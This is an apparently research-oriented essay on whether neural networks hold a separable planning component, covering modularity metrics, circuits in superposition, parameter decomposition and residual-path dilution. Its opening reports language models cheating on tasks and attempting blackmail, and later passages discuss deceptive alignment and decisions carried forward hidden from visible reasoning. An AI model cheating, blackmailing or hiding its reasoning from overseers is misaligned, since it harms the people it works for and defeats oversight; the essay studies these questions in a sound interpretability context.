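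The author was trying to explain why the LLMs of early 2026 seemed capable without being the relentless optimizers the author would have predicted in 2019. When these models cheated on tasks or tried blackmail, their actions looked opportunistic, like one more strategy to try, and the models made little effort to hide them afterwards. A shallow process for choosing circuits would produce this behaviour, but an early stage of agency might too. The author acknowledged the rival prediction that the problems of strong optimization would appear by the end of 2026 or in the five years after.

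A reader suggested why training might produce such a network. Evolution makes random changes and selects them over whole lifetimes, which favours abilities useful in many situations. Gradient descent computes how to improve the response to each training example and averages those changes, which may favour many narrow circuits. The reader called this an unpolished theory. Hubinger and colleagues' model suggests the opposite when the environment is varied enough.

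If shallow circuits outweigh the planner, even a planner with a terrible goal can't do much. Safety work would then consist mainly of finding harmful circuits and weakening them. The proposal includes a very speculative guess that a model with a trillion parameters holds fewer than a quadrillion circuits, and that thorough training could check nearly all of them. Checking a quadrillion circuits one at a time, at a million per second, would take about 32 years, but training can affect many at once.

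Several readers objected to the idea that safe circuits would make a safe model. One asked what it would mean for a circuit that adds numbers or recalls a fact to be aligned. Another pointed out that logic gates are as shallow as a circuit can be, yet enough of them together can run any program. This second point also weakens the argument that a model made of many shallow circuits must be weak at planning, because the planner itself could consist of shallow circuits working together, and counting circuits doesn't reveal whether they do.

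In an earlier discussion, a defender of a similar picture argued that LLMs match text against a vast store of mostly shallow patterns, each of which adds its own prediction to the residual stream. The defender took the success of these models as evidence that powerful thinking doesn't need general-purpose search. A critic accepted this description of current models but argued that any architecture powerful enough for human-level general intelligence would have to support search, and would bring back the danger of a wrong internal objective.

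The 2026 proposal identifies chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out and reads as it continues, as the greatest difficulty. Each pass through the network may be shallow, but a long text links many passes. The proposal compares the process to a row of copies of one person, each of whom hears the words so far, thinks for about a second and adds a word. A word or word fragment carries roughly ten bits, so 1,000 of them would supply 10,000 bits of optimization if the bits added up, but the author doubted that they do.

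Readers pointed out in reply that a later pass can read the internal results that earlier layers computed for previous words, as well as the words themselves, so a decision can carry forward without appearing in the text. The author conceded that long chains of thought might make the whole account irrelevant. A one-sentence plan written near the start of the reasoning could affect thousands of later passes, each consisting almost entirely of heuristics.

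## The view that no separate part does the optimizing, and what measures of modularity show

On a third view, a network has no planner separate from its heuristics, and the heuristics together do whatever optimizing the network does. If this is right, it makes no sense to ask whether the planner or the heuristics prevail, or what "the optimizing part" controls, because both questions assume that the planner and the heuristics are separate.

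### Optimization without an optimizer

A chess grandmaster with one second to choose a move can't work through many lines of play, so the move comes from a trained sense of what suits the position. That sense comes from years of chess, including many hours of working out lines with more time. The move therefore reflects a lot of search, even though the player is hardly searching when making it.

Even when they have time to think, strong players rely on a complicated stack of heuristics that include parts of several search procedures. They ignore most branches without examining them, and in some positions they already know the best play for the next five moves, so they can skip the calculation. The people who drew this comparison expect trained networks to work in much the same way.

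Their main reason is architectural. Tree search repeats one small operation many times, which an ordinary program does with a loop. A transformer runs each of its blocks once per word, and each block has its own parameters. To repeat an operation ten times in one pass, the transformer would need about ten copies of the operation in successive blocks, and those parameters would be better used to hold more heuristics. They concede that recurrent networks, which run the same block repeatedly, would need a new argument.

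They also doubt that it is useful to ask whether a model is "really" searching. A transformer's attention layers scan the earlier words and reweight them, which could count as search under a generous reading of the definition. They would rather ask whether a model can make long-term plans that end in catastrophe. They think this ability grows gradually, so no warning sign marks the moment when a model starts to optimize.

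The view predicts that a general language model such as GPT-3 would play chess mostly by refined heuristics, without calling on an internal optimizer. It also predicts that the model would use different circuits for chess and Go, although a single tree-search procedure can play both. One reader accepted most of this but expected many heuristics to call on a few shared problem-solving circuits. In that case, the network would contain something like a planner, though not a tidy one. Researchers have since found a planner in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, but that network is recurrent, so the finding doesn't settle the question for transformers.

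A more radical version is the "one-big-circuit" picture, which someone proposed as an alternative to shard theory. Each reward could slightly adjust the whole network, making some actions more likely and others less, until every part contributes to every decision. Shards would have to be loosely connected subnetworks, so such a network would have no shards and no planner to direct them. The evidence at the time was mixed. In image classifiers, dog detectors use fur detectors, which use curve detectors, and each layer depends on many features of the one below. Transformers seemed to have more self-contained circuits, perhaps because their blocks add to a common stream. Hardly anyone had looked inside large networks trained by reinforcement learning, where shards should form.

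A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) makes a related point about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal. Writing for himself rather than for ARC, he says that checking neurons one at a time could not rule out deception, because it "lives in how the components interact". He wants to break models into pieces that are simple and can't "conspire". This is a good argument against looking for a single bad neuron but a weaker one against looking for a circuit, since a circuit includes the connections among its components. The interactions that make up a plan might involve 300 units or all the units in the network.

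The third view also risks being true by definition. Any computation breaks down into simple steps, so even a textbook tree search is a bag of heuristics if the bag can be any size. A defender of a similar hypothesis about networks admits that this is its biggest weakness. A real disagreement has to be about separation, meaning whether someone can damage or redirect the planning without doing the same to everything else.

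### How connections cluster

The oldest way to look for separate parts is to examine the connections between neurons. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) defines modularity as the property that lets one split a network into subnetworks based on its connectivity. Researchers usually draw the neurons as points and the connections as lines, and ignore the direction of the signals.

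The standard measure for such a graph is

Q = Σ(eᵢᵢ − aᵢ²),

where the sum runs over the groups, eᵢᵢ is the share of all connection weight that lies inside group i, and aᵢ is the share of connection ends that belong to its neurons. If connections ignored the groups, a share of about aᵢ² would fall inside group i by chance, so Q measures the excess over chance.

Suppose that a network has two equal groups, with 40 percent of the connection weight inside each. Each group has half of the connection ends, so chance would put 25 percent of the weight inside it. Q is then (0.40 − 0.25) + (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.3. It would be 0 for random connections, and 0.5 if no connection ran between the groups.

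Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, used a different measure, the normalized cut. (This is the same Daniel Filan who interviewed Hubinger.) For each group, one takes the weight of the connections that leave it and divides by the summed connection weight of all its neurons, then adds up the results. In symbols,

n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ)/vol(Xᵢ),

where Xᵢ is a group, X̄ᵢ is everything outside it, W is the weight between them and vol is the summed weight. In the example with two groups, a fifth of each group's weight leaves it, so the n-cut is 0.4. With random connections, half would leave and the n-cut would be 1. Lower values mean cleaner clusters.

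Filan and colleagues divided every network into 12 groups. If 12 equal groups were unrelated to the wiring, eleven twelfths of each group's weight would connect it to other groups, and the n-cut would be 11. Their untrained networks came close, with n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4 for simple networks with four hidden layers and 10.90 to 10.95 for small convolutional image networks.

Almost any uneven set of weights allows some grouping that looks better than chance, so Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer of a trained network, usually 50 times, and checked whether the real arrangement clustered better than the shuffled ones. Simple networks trained with dropout, which switches off units at random, often clustered better than all 50 shuffles. Pruning, which deleted 90 percent of the weights, lowered the n-cut itself. Medium-sized networks trained on the CIFAR-10 image set mostly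 clustered no better than their shuffles, unless training combined dropout with pruning. All the large image classifiers they tested clustered better than their shuffles.

They also tried to produce clusters through the choice of task. One set of networks saw two half-width digits side by side and had to give the last digit of their sum. Another set saw two digits of the same class and only had to name the class. Reading the halves separately should help a network add. Relative to their shuffles, the networks that had to add were more clustered than the others, but not in absolute terms.

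The effects are modest. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier study from Filan's group, describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Every network trained on a set of clothing images clustered better than all 320 of its shuffled versions, but only one in ten of those trained on CIFAR-10 did.

A cluster also doesn't necessarily have its own function. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021), hand-built networks with fairly high structural modularity showed almost no functional modularity. The subnetworks reliably specialized only when very few connections ran between them. So finding a neat cluster in the delivery robot's network wouldn't show that the cluster was the planner, or even that it had a single function.

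### Which weights a task needs

A more direct approach is to find which weights a network needs for a given subtask. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained a network, froze its weights, and then learned a mask that keeps or deletes each one. The mask's training objective rewards good performance on one subtask and penalizes each weight kept. The surviving weights are the module for that subtask. Inverting the mask deletes exactly those weights and shows what the network can do without them.

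In one experiment, a network received two pairs of numbers through separate inputs and had to give the last two digits of each pair's sum. An ordinary feedforward network had the following average accuracies.

| Weights kept | Accuracy on first pair | Accuracy on second pair |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those needed for the first pair | 100% | 1% |
| All except those needed for the first pair | 20% | 94% |

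The network had learned addition separately in two places. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, separated the sums even more cleanly. After the first pair's weights were removed, it scored 2 percent on the first pair and 100 percent on the second. When the two tasks were addition and multiplication, with the same inputs and outputs, the modules overlapped most near the input and output. Whether two tasks shared weights depended more on whether they shared inputs and outputs than on whether they were the same task.

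Csordás and colleagues found the same pattern in other networks. Networks that translated commands such as "jump twice" into actions used special weights for particular combinations of words, even though the same rules applied to every combination. Image classifiers had weights that mattered for only one class. Deleting the weights for airplanes made the network mistake airplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds, but did little harm to its performance on other classes.

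Removing one function left the others mostly intact, which counts against the one-big-circuit picture. The results fit the prediction about chess and Go fairly well, but they also count against the idea of a single general-purpose search that all the heuristics use. Csordás and colleagues suspect that ordinary networks have difficulty routing different data to one shared module, and so learn the same thing again wherever it is needed. Such a network could have several small planners, each tied to its own context, and changing the target of one would leave the rest as they were. However, the networks tested were small, and none of the tasks required planning.

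### Separate functions in the same neurons

Deleting individual weights or neurons can also miss a separation that exists. Suppose two neurons in the delivery robot's network together encode the target room's number and the speed. The first holds the room number plus the speed, and the second holds the room number minus the speed. For room 12 at speed 3, they hold 15 and 9. Neither neuron represents the room or the speed alone, so deleting either neuron disrupts both values.

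Yet half the sum of the two neurons' values is always the room, and half the difference is always the speed. Adding 18 to both neurons sends the robot to room 30. They now hold 33 and 27, so half the sum is 30 and half the difference is still 3. The room and the speed are separate functions, but each is spread across both neurons.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for this kind of separation in real networks. They used the double dissociation, a criterion from neuroscience, which requires that damaging one part of a network, A, impairs one function and spares the other, while damaging another part, B, does the reverse. They searched for A and B at several levels. At the unit level, they could only sort neurons into groups. At the orthogonal level, they could first rotate the activity, as taking sums and differences does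 in the robot example. At the linear level, they could also stretch it, so the two sets of directions did not have to be at right angles.

Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 11 tasks from cognitive science and compared two of the tasks. One is to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other is to report which of two stimuli is stronger. They then removed each candidate part while the network ran and scored the dissociation, with a lower score if the damage spread to the wrong task. They did this for two kinds of network, which differ in the function each unit applies to its input.

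| Level of the separation | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Someone who examined only the neurons of the tanh networks, as earlier researchers had, would have concluded that the networks had no modules.

The separation looked just as clear in pretrained image and language models. An image's nearest neighbours in the "style" part of one model's activity shared its style 16 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the "content" part did. The best grouping of neurons gave a ratio of only 1.1. Grammar and meaning separated in a similar way in language models. The test was weaker for these pretrained models, however, because Saha and colleagues only measured which items lay close together. They did not remove a part to see whether the model lost an ability,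 which they name as the next step. The two tasks in the recurrent networks also have no computation in common, whereas a planner and the heuristics it consults would share a good deal, including the robot's image processing.

### Circuits in superposition

Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, worked out a construction that shows how many whole circuits a network can pack into the same neurons before they interfere with each other. The construction fits T small networks, which do unrelated jobs and have n parameters each, into one large network. It requires that any given input use only a few of the small networks, at most k at a time.

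Each small network gets its own random set of directions in the large residual stream. In a wide stream, random directions are nearly at right angles to each other. Two of them typically overlap by about 1/√D, where D is the stream's width, or 1 percent for a stream 10,000 numbers wide. So a small network that reads from its own directions picks up only faint noise from the others.

The neurons need a different method, because the large network has far fewer of them than the small networks have in total. Several neurons in the large network together represent each neuron in a small network, and each also helps represent neurons in many other small networks. If another circuit activates a few of these neurons by mistake, the average over the whole set stays close to the right value.

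The large network needs roughly k × T × n parameters, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so its capacity depends on its number of weights rather than its number of neurons. For example, suppose each small network has 10 neurons per layer and a stream 10 numbers wide, and both figures are 10,000 for the large network. The large network could fit 1,000 small networks if each had its own neurons. If they shared neurons and 10 were active at a time, the formula gives about 100,000.

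These circuits share neurons but perform separate functions. The large network's parameters are the sum of T sets, one for each small network, so subtracting one set removes that network's function and leaves the others working. The small networks can also work in series, with one taking another's output as its input. One of them could be a planner. Every neuron it used would also belong to other circuits, so clustering neurons would not reveal it, but replacing its set of parameters could give it a new target without changing the other circuits.

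The noise in the construction grows with the square root of k, the number of active circuits, so quadrupling k doubles the noise. The circuits can share the network only if few are active at once, and a planner that consults many heuristics at once would strain that condition. The construction shows only that such a network can exist. Apollo Research warns that real networks probably don't work exactly this way, and that nobody knows whether real data is sparse enough for training to favour such circuits.

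### Taking real networks apart

If a network's parameters are a sum of separate mechanisms, researchers should be able to recover those mechanisms. They call this parameter decomposition. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an early version, which allows a mechanism to span several layers and overlap with others. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes that version as splitting a network into components that add up to the original and picking the few that matter most for each example.

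Later versions break each weight matrix into simple pieces that each read one pattern from the incoming activity and write one pattern out. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) requires that the pieces sum to the original weights, that each piece be as simple as possible, and that each input use as few pieces as possible. It must also be possible to remove any combination of the pieces an input doesn't use without changing the output.

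Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this to a complete but tiny language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They got about 10,000 pieces in use, of which the model needed an average of 205, or about 2 percent, at each position in a text. Many of the 10,000 had a recognizable role, such as responding to forms of the verb "to be".

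The pieces are often spread across several of the parts that engineers built. A transformer's attention layers consist of heads, which copy information from earlier words, and researchers have usually treated each head as a unit. Bushnaq and colleagues found that a single pair of pieces, spread over several heads, was responsible for attention to the previous word in the model's second layer, even though one head there attends mostly to that word and seems to be the part that does this job. When they removed one of the pair, attention to recent words fell sharply. Removing the pair's joint contribution destroyed this attention in every head where it had been strong or moderate.

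So a small functional part can exist without a separate location in the network, at least in a small model. But the description in terms of pieces leaves a lot out. With only the pieces marked as important, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 percent of its training compute. Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the most damaging way to remove pieces marked as unimportant. After 20 steps, the output had changed somewhat, with a divergence of 0.83 from the original. After 160 steps, the divergence was 25, and the output had little to do with the original. They don't think a decomposition should survive every such attack. Still, pieces that look irrelevant one at a time can matter a great deal in combination, as the ARC researcher worried.

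The method is also partly circular, because it rewards a description in which few pieces are active, and Bushnaq and colleagues assume that networks have distinct parts that do different things on different inputs. Someone who believes in one big circuit could reply that the method would split almost anything into pieces. Testing what happens when pieces are removed guards against this, but the results of that test are partial. The targeted version of the method decomposes only what a model uses on a chosen set of inputs, which takes much less compute. Researchers could try it on inputs that require planning.

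OpenAI researchers instead trained models to be easy to take apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of the weights to zero during training, leaving only about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks in Python code. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted text equally well.

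The circuit that closes a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the string. Across the tasks, the circuits could still do the job with every other node frozen at its average value, and deleting them from an otherwise intact model badly hurt performance. These tests are stricter than most tests of circuits, though how much such tests can establish is a separate question.

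Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading system this way. Even in sparse models, Gao and colleagues found some concepts spread across nodes that also had other functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights have an interpretable role in sparse models but not in dense ones. The neat layout of sparse models comes partly from the training constraint, so a large dense model may not have one.

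But another experiment by Gao and colleagues suggests that dense models can keep functions separate without the neat layout. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate each model's activity into the other's. Then they gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's record of the mark to "single", and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The same method worked less well on a task about where to put a colon. They call these results preliminary.

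### When engineers draw the boundaries

Some large language models have modules by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, many blocks contain a set of subnetworks called experts, and a router sends each word to a few of them. This is a strong form of structural modularity. If each expert also had a distinct function, researchers might hope to find one that does the planning and switch it off.

Researchers disagree about how far the experts in mixture-of-experts models specialize. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) presents experts as specialists in narrow operations. Some join word fragments, some keep formatting valid, and some in the middle and later layers handle a subject area. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) places the specialization in neurons instead. The neurons that matter for a given subject are concentrated in a few experts, which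 explains why the router seems to choose some experts more often than others. But these neurons overlap with those for other subjects, and the experts are not clearly divided by subject.

The degree of specialization also varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compares how strongly routers favour each expert for Hebrew and for English text. In a Qwen model, 56.2 percent of the experts had a measurable preference for one language, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model.

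Deactivating experts gives more direct evidence. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) uses questions that a model can answer in some languages but not in others to locate the experts behind an answer. Deactivating those experts made the model lose the answer far more often than deactivating random ones did, but far from every time. It worked least often for questions that the model could answer in more than 80 percent of the languages, possibly because the model stores such facts in several places. If planning is as useful as a widely known fact, it may be just as hard to remove by deactivating experts.

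### Whether a planner needs a place of its own

A planner can steer without structural modularity. In the two-neuron example, the target and the speed share both neurons, but changing the target still changes where the robot goes. The steering test works equally well on a direction in the network's activity, a set of parameter pieces, or a block of neurons. Structure matters more to people who want to find or remove the planner, because they don't know in advance which directions or pieces to look for.

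If a network's parts are functionally separable, whether an optimizing part steers it has a clear answer, but the answer may be no. The robot's network could represent the target room in perfectly separate directions that no later block uses. Or later blocks could use them, but the charging rule could override their effect. Double dissociations rule out the first possibility for the tasks tested, since damaging a part that no later block uses wouldn't impair performance. They don't rule out the second, because the two tasks never compete for the same output.

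Separation also comes in degrees. If every attempt to change the target room also made the robot faster and less careful around people, researchers couldn't tell which change had caused a new outcome. Most of the separations demonstrated so far are between fairly simple functions, such as two sums or the two kinds of quotation mark. A planner that consults its heuristics at every step will probably be harder to isolate, and the partial results from parameter decomposition suggest that some entanglement will remain.

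If one big circuit did everything, nobody could change the network's target without changing other things too, and there would be no separate planner whose control could be measured. That wouldn't make the network much safer, because it could still push the world toward some outcome, just as a chess grandmaster can still win games at one second a move. If the grandmaster's quick moves change when asked to play for a draw, then a goal is steering them with hardly any search during the game. If they stay the same, the aim of winning is built into the heuristics, and changing it would take retraining.

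## Whether a residual network averages out any single circuit

A planner can be a distinct part of a network and still have too little effect to matter. In a residual network, its output is added to the same running sum as every other block's output, and the others might outweigh it. Dilution is this weakening of one part's effect by the contributions of many others. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) gave the best-known reason to expect dilution. They argued that a deep residual network works like a large collection of shallower networks and hardly depends on any one of them.

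### Eight paths through three blocks

Take a network with only three blocks. Each adds its computation to what it receives, so substituting each step into the next gives

x₃ = x₂ + f₃(x₂)

= x₁ + f₂(x₁) + f₃(x₁ + f₂(x₁))

= x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₀ + f₁(x₀)) + f₃(x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₀ + f₁(x₀))).

If the blocks are linear, a block's output for a sum equals the sum of its outputs for the parts. Then f₂(x₀ + f₁(x₀)) splits into f₂(x₀) and f₂(f₁(x₀)), the last term splits into four, and the whole expression becomes a sum of eight terms.

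| Blocks entered | Terms | Number of paths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x₀ | 1 |
| 1 | f₁(x₀), f₂(x₀), f₃(x₀) | 3 |
| 2 | f₂(f₁(x₀)), f₃(f₁(x₀)), f₃(f₂(x₀)) | 3 |
| 3 | f₃(f₂(f₁(x₀))) | 1 |

Each term is a path from input to output. At every block, a path either enters the block's computation or skips it, so three blocks give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths and n blocks give 2ⁿ. The number of paths that enter exactly k blocks is n!/(k!(n − k)!). These counts follow a binomial distribution, which peaks at half the depth. A network of 40 blocks has about 1.1 trillion paths, and 96 percent of them enter between 14 and 26 blocks. An older design such as VGG, an image classifier whose layers replace what they receive, has only one path, which goes through every layer.

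### Deleting and shuffling blocks

To find out whether the paths depend on one another, Veit and colleagues trained a residual network with 54 blocks on the CIFAR-10 images and then deleted one block at a time, without retraining. They did the same with the layers of a 15-layer VGG network. Deleting any layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance, but deleting most blocks of the residual network had no noticeable effect. Accuracy fell modestly when they deleted one of the few blocks that shrink the image. A residual network with 66 blocks, trained on the larger ImageNet collection, gave similar results.

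The number of paths may explain this. Deleting a block removes half of a residual network's paths and leaves the rest intact, whereas deleting a VGG layer breaks the only path. Deleting more blocks raised the error smoothly. With 10 of the 54 blocks deleted, about one path in 1,000 remained (2⁴⁴ out of 2⁵⁴), and the network still classified roughly 80 percent of the images correctly. It did much worse with 20 deleted. Swapping blocks at random, so that some late ones ran before early ones, also raised the error gradually.

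Veit and colleagues then measured how much gradient reaches the input along paths of each length. They sent the gradient back through k randomly chosen blocks and around all the others, repeating this 1,000 times for each k. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially as k grew. Paths of medium length are the most numerous, but so little gradient passes along each one that paths of 5 to 17 blocks, only 0.45 percent of all paths, supplied almost all of the total. A network retrained with just 23 random blocks active at each step, which kept its paths short, had an error rate of 5.96 percent, which was not statistically significantly different from the full network's 6.10 percent.

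### The dilution argument

These results suggest an argument that the delivery robot's planner can't have much effect. The planner occupies blocks 18 to 23 of 40, and half of all paths skip any given block, so only about 1.6 percent of paths pass through all six. If a complete search needs all six steps in order, the other 98.4 percent contain at most part of it. Short paths are even less likely to include the whole planner. Among those that enter ten blocks, about one in 18,000 does. If the output is something like an average over paths, the heuristics will outweigh the planner, whatever its objective.

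The robot can't find its way without blocks 1 to 17, which process the camera images, yet by the same count only one path in 131,072 runs through all of them. A small share of the paths therefore doesn't show that the network averages a circuit out.

The planner's share of the paths also depends on how they are counted. Each transformer block has two layers, and each layer adds its own output to the stream. If the layers are counted separately, as *Depth Memory* (2026) does, the planner's six blocks become twelve layers and its share drops from one in 64 to one in 4,096, although the network computes the same thing. One could equally count the paths that enter at least one planner block, which are 98.4 percent of the total. The share of one in 64 is also the same whether the network has 40 blocks or 400, whereas dilution should get worse as other parts are added.

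### Why a share of paths isn't a share of influence

Blocks differ in the scale of their output, so paths through them differ in weight. *Transforming Rank* (2026) expresses the gradient of a residual network as a product with one factor per block, which does expand into 2ⁿ paths. If β is the scale of each block's output, a path through k blocks carries a factor of βᵏ. For blocks that are otherwise alike, a path through the six planner blocks has a millionth of the weight of a path that skips them if β is 0.1, and 64 times the weight if β is 2. Veit and colleagues also found unequal weights in their own measurement, where fewer than half a percent of the paths supplied nearly all the gradient.

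Blocks also write to different directions in the residual stream. If only the planner writes to the directions that represent the target room, the other 34 blocks don't dilute its signal. If each of them instead adds either 1 or −1 to that signal at random, most of this cancels, leaving a typical total of about 6 (the square root of 34), and a planner that adds 20 still determines the result. But if all 34 push against the planner, they add up to 34 and outweigh it. So the heuristics can outweigh the planner only if they oppose it fairly consistently in the same directions.

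Later blocks also respond nonlinearly to their input. For example, a block might output 1 if its input exceeds 10, and 0 otherwise. If the planner and a heuristic each contribute 6, the block receives 12 and outputs 1. The path expansion would treat the two contributions separately, get 0 for each, and predict a total of 0. If the planner's contribution fell from 6 to 3, the block's output would fall to 0, even though its total input had dropped by only a quarter.

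Real blocks contain nonlinear steps like this, so the eight-path expansion isn't exact. A reviewer for NIPS (2016), the machine-learning conference that published Veit and colleagues' paper, raised this objection and argued that without linearity, the number of paths grows only in proportion to the number of blocks. Another reviewer saw at most four models in the three-block formula, which matches the four terms it has without assuming linearity. For the robot, that leaves 41 terms instead of a trillion paths. The planner supplies six of them, and its output can change each of the 17 that come after it.

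The reviewers also complained that the paper never defines "ensemble". One of them proposed a simpler reason why the network survives deletion: each block's output is small compared with the sum of all of them. This reviewer had run experiments that supported the explanation, and pointed out that an "echo chamber", in which every member votes the same way, would also survive the loss of a member without averaging anything out.

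Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, derived a version of the expansion for nonlinear blocks. They multiply each block's output by a number λ and obtain

xₙ = x₀ + λ Σ Fᵢ(x₀) + λ² Σ F′ⱼ(x₀)Fᵢ(x₀) + …,

where the second sum runs over every pair in which block i comes before block j. F′ⱼ is the derivative of block j, which measures how much the block's output changes when its input changes slightly. With 40 blocks, the first sum has 40 terms and the second has 780. Dherin and Munn regard the formula as proof of the ensemble view, because adding blocks adds terms.

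But a planner could still have a large effect through the second sum, even if its output is small. If block j controls the wheels and is very sensitive to the target room, F′ⱼ is large, and it multiplies whatever the planner, block i, writes. The formula's later terms, which involve higher derivatives, can be ignored only when the blocks' outputs are small enough. Dherin and Munn found that setting λ to 1/n, which turns the first sum into a plain average, let very deep networks train without the usual normalization but lowered their test accuracy. Setting λ to 1/√n recovered much or all of the lost accuracy. For 40 blocks, 1/n is 2.5 percent and 1/√n is about 16 percent, so the networks that worked better diluted each block less.

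### Whether long paths gain weight

A planner that needs several consecutive blocks depends on fairly long paths, and training may strengthen these paths. In *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, Littwin and Wolf (2016) modelled the total weight of the paths of each length. In a very deep network, this weight peaks at a fraction β/(1 + β) of the full depth, where β rises with the scale of the network's parameters. The peak is at 9 percent of the depth when β is 0.1, a third when β is 0.5, and two thirds when β is 2.

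With common starting values, the peak lies below half the depth. Littwin and Wolf argue that once the short paths have little left to improve, training increases the scale and shifts weight to longer paths. The relevant scaling factors did grow when they trained a ten-layer network to distinguish 50 artificial clusters of data. If they are right, a six-block search could be negligible early in training and influential later. However, their mathematics comes from the physics of disordered magnets and relies on assumptions that they acknowledge don't hold in real networks. Veit and colleagues found that short paths still supplied most of the gradient in a trained network.

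In *ResNets Are Deeper Than You Think*, Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand (2025) took a trained 23-layer image classifier and continued training it with a penalty on every nonlinear unit, so that a unit would stay nonlinear only if the benefit outweighed the penalty. In one version, training could make part of a layer linear, which allowed the network to have both short and long paths. In the other, it had to make the whole layer linear or none of it, so all paths had the same length.

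On ImageNet, the mixed networks were more accurate than equally deep uniform ones once the average path had fewer than about 12 nonlinear steps. They also kept some long paths despite the penalty, which suggests that those paths were useful. Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand caution that networks trained this way from scratch might behave differently. The experiment also does not show what the long paths compute.

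### Removing layers from language models

Language models also tolerate losing layers, though less evenly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the single-deletion experiment in a transformer and found that only the first layer was crucial. Removing any other layer barely worsened predictions. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy, and those with more layers were more robust.

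*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) reports that scores on MMLU, an exam with four options per question, held up until researchers had removed 20 to 55 percent of the layers, depending on the model, and then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. A network that only averaged its layers' contributions should get worse gradually as layers are removed, so the abrupt fall is some evidence against pure averaging. It is not decisive, because a multiple-choice score can hide a gradual decline until a wrong option overtakes the right one.

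Some single layers matter a great deal. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) identifies a few early "cornerstone layers", and removing one of them can leave a model close to random guessing. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that removing certain single layers sharply lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on a set of programming tasks, both of which require a model to write out a solution. The location of these layers varied between models. Planning should matter more in writing a program than in picking one of four answers, so the robustness on MMLU is little evidence about planning. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking even a handful of neurons can reduce a model to repetitive, meaningless output.

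*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) examined how layers depend on one another, mostly in Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K problems. Layers in the second half of the model, apart from the last few, changed the residual stream much less relative to its size than layers in the first half did. Skipping one of these later layers had little effect on what subsequent layers computed and almost none on later words, but it affected the prediction of the current word about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The first half seems to gather information that other layers build on, while the second half mostly adjusts the odds of the next word. A planner in such a model would probably need to do its work in the first half if other layers have to act on its target.

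Csordás and colleagues also found no evidence that models use deeper layers for harder problems or for questions with more steps. This is evidence against a long step-by-step search within a single pass, but not against a short search or planning spread over many words.

The later layers change the stream so little partly because the stream has grown by the time it reaches them. Most current language models rescale the stream before passing it to a layer, but add the layer's output to the original, unscaled stream. An output of size 1 is half the size of a stream of size 2, but only 2 percent of a stream of size 50. *SiameseNorm* (2026) describes nearly exponential growth in the stream and argues that deep layers must learn to produce ever larger outputs to keep the same relative effect. Researchers call the problem "Pre-LN dilution", according to *DepthBench* (2026), which tests designs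 meant to reduce it. This dilution depends on the strength of each output, not on the number of paths, and it mainly weakens the influence of planners in late layers.

### What averaging removes

The best recent case for averaging comes from measurements of how loss falls with depth. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula to about 200 data points from language models of different sizes. The part of the loss that depends on depth fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, with an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3. Averaging would give an exponent of 1. If ℓ layers estimate the same thing with independent errors, the error of their average shrinks as 1/√ℓ. Near the minimum, this part of the loss is proportional to the square of the error, so it shrinks as 1/ℓ.

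The activity inside the models fits this account. In a small language model, the middle layers each turned the stream by a similarly small angle for 99.6 percent of words and word fragments. Neighbouring layers made changes that had little in common, whereas successive steps along a smooth course would have resembled one another. Liu and colleagues also trained small residual networks to imitate a deeper one. The exponent was close to 1 when the deeper network's blocks were unrelated to each other. With identical blocks, it approached 3 by the end of training, at least in the networks that trained well.

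The explanation is still uncertain. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) also finds that loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to depth, but its title points to a different cause. Liu and colleagues concede that they can't rule out other mechanisms and that their statistics don't show what any individual layer does.

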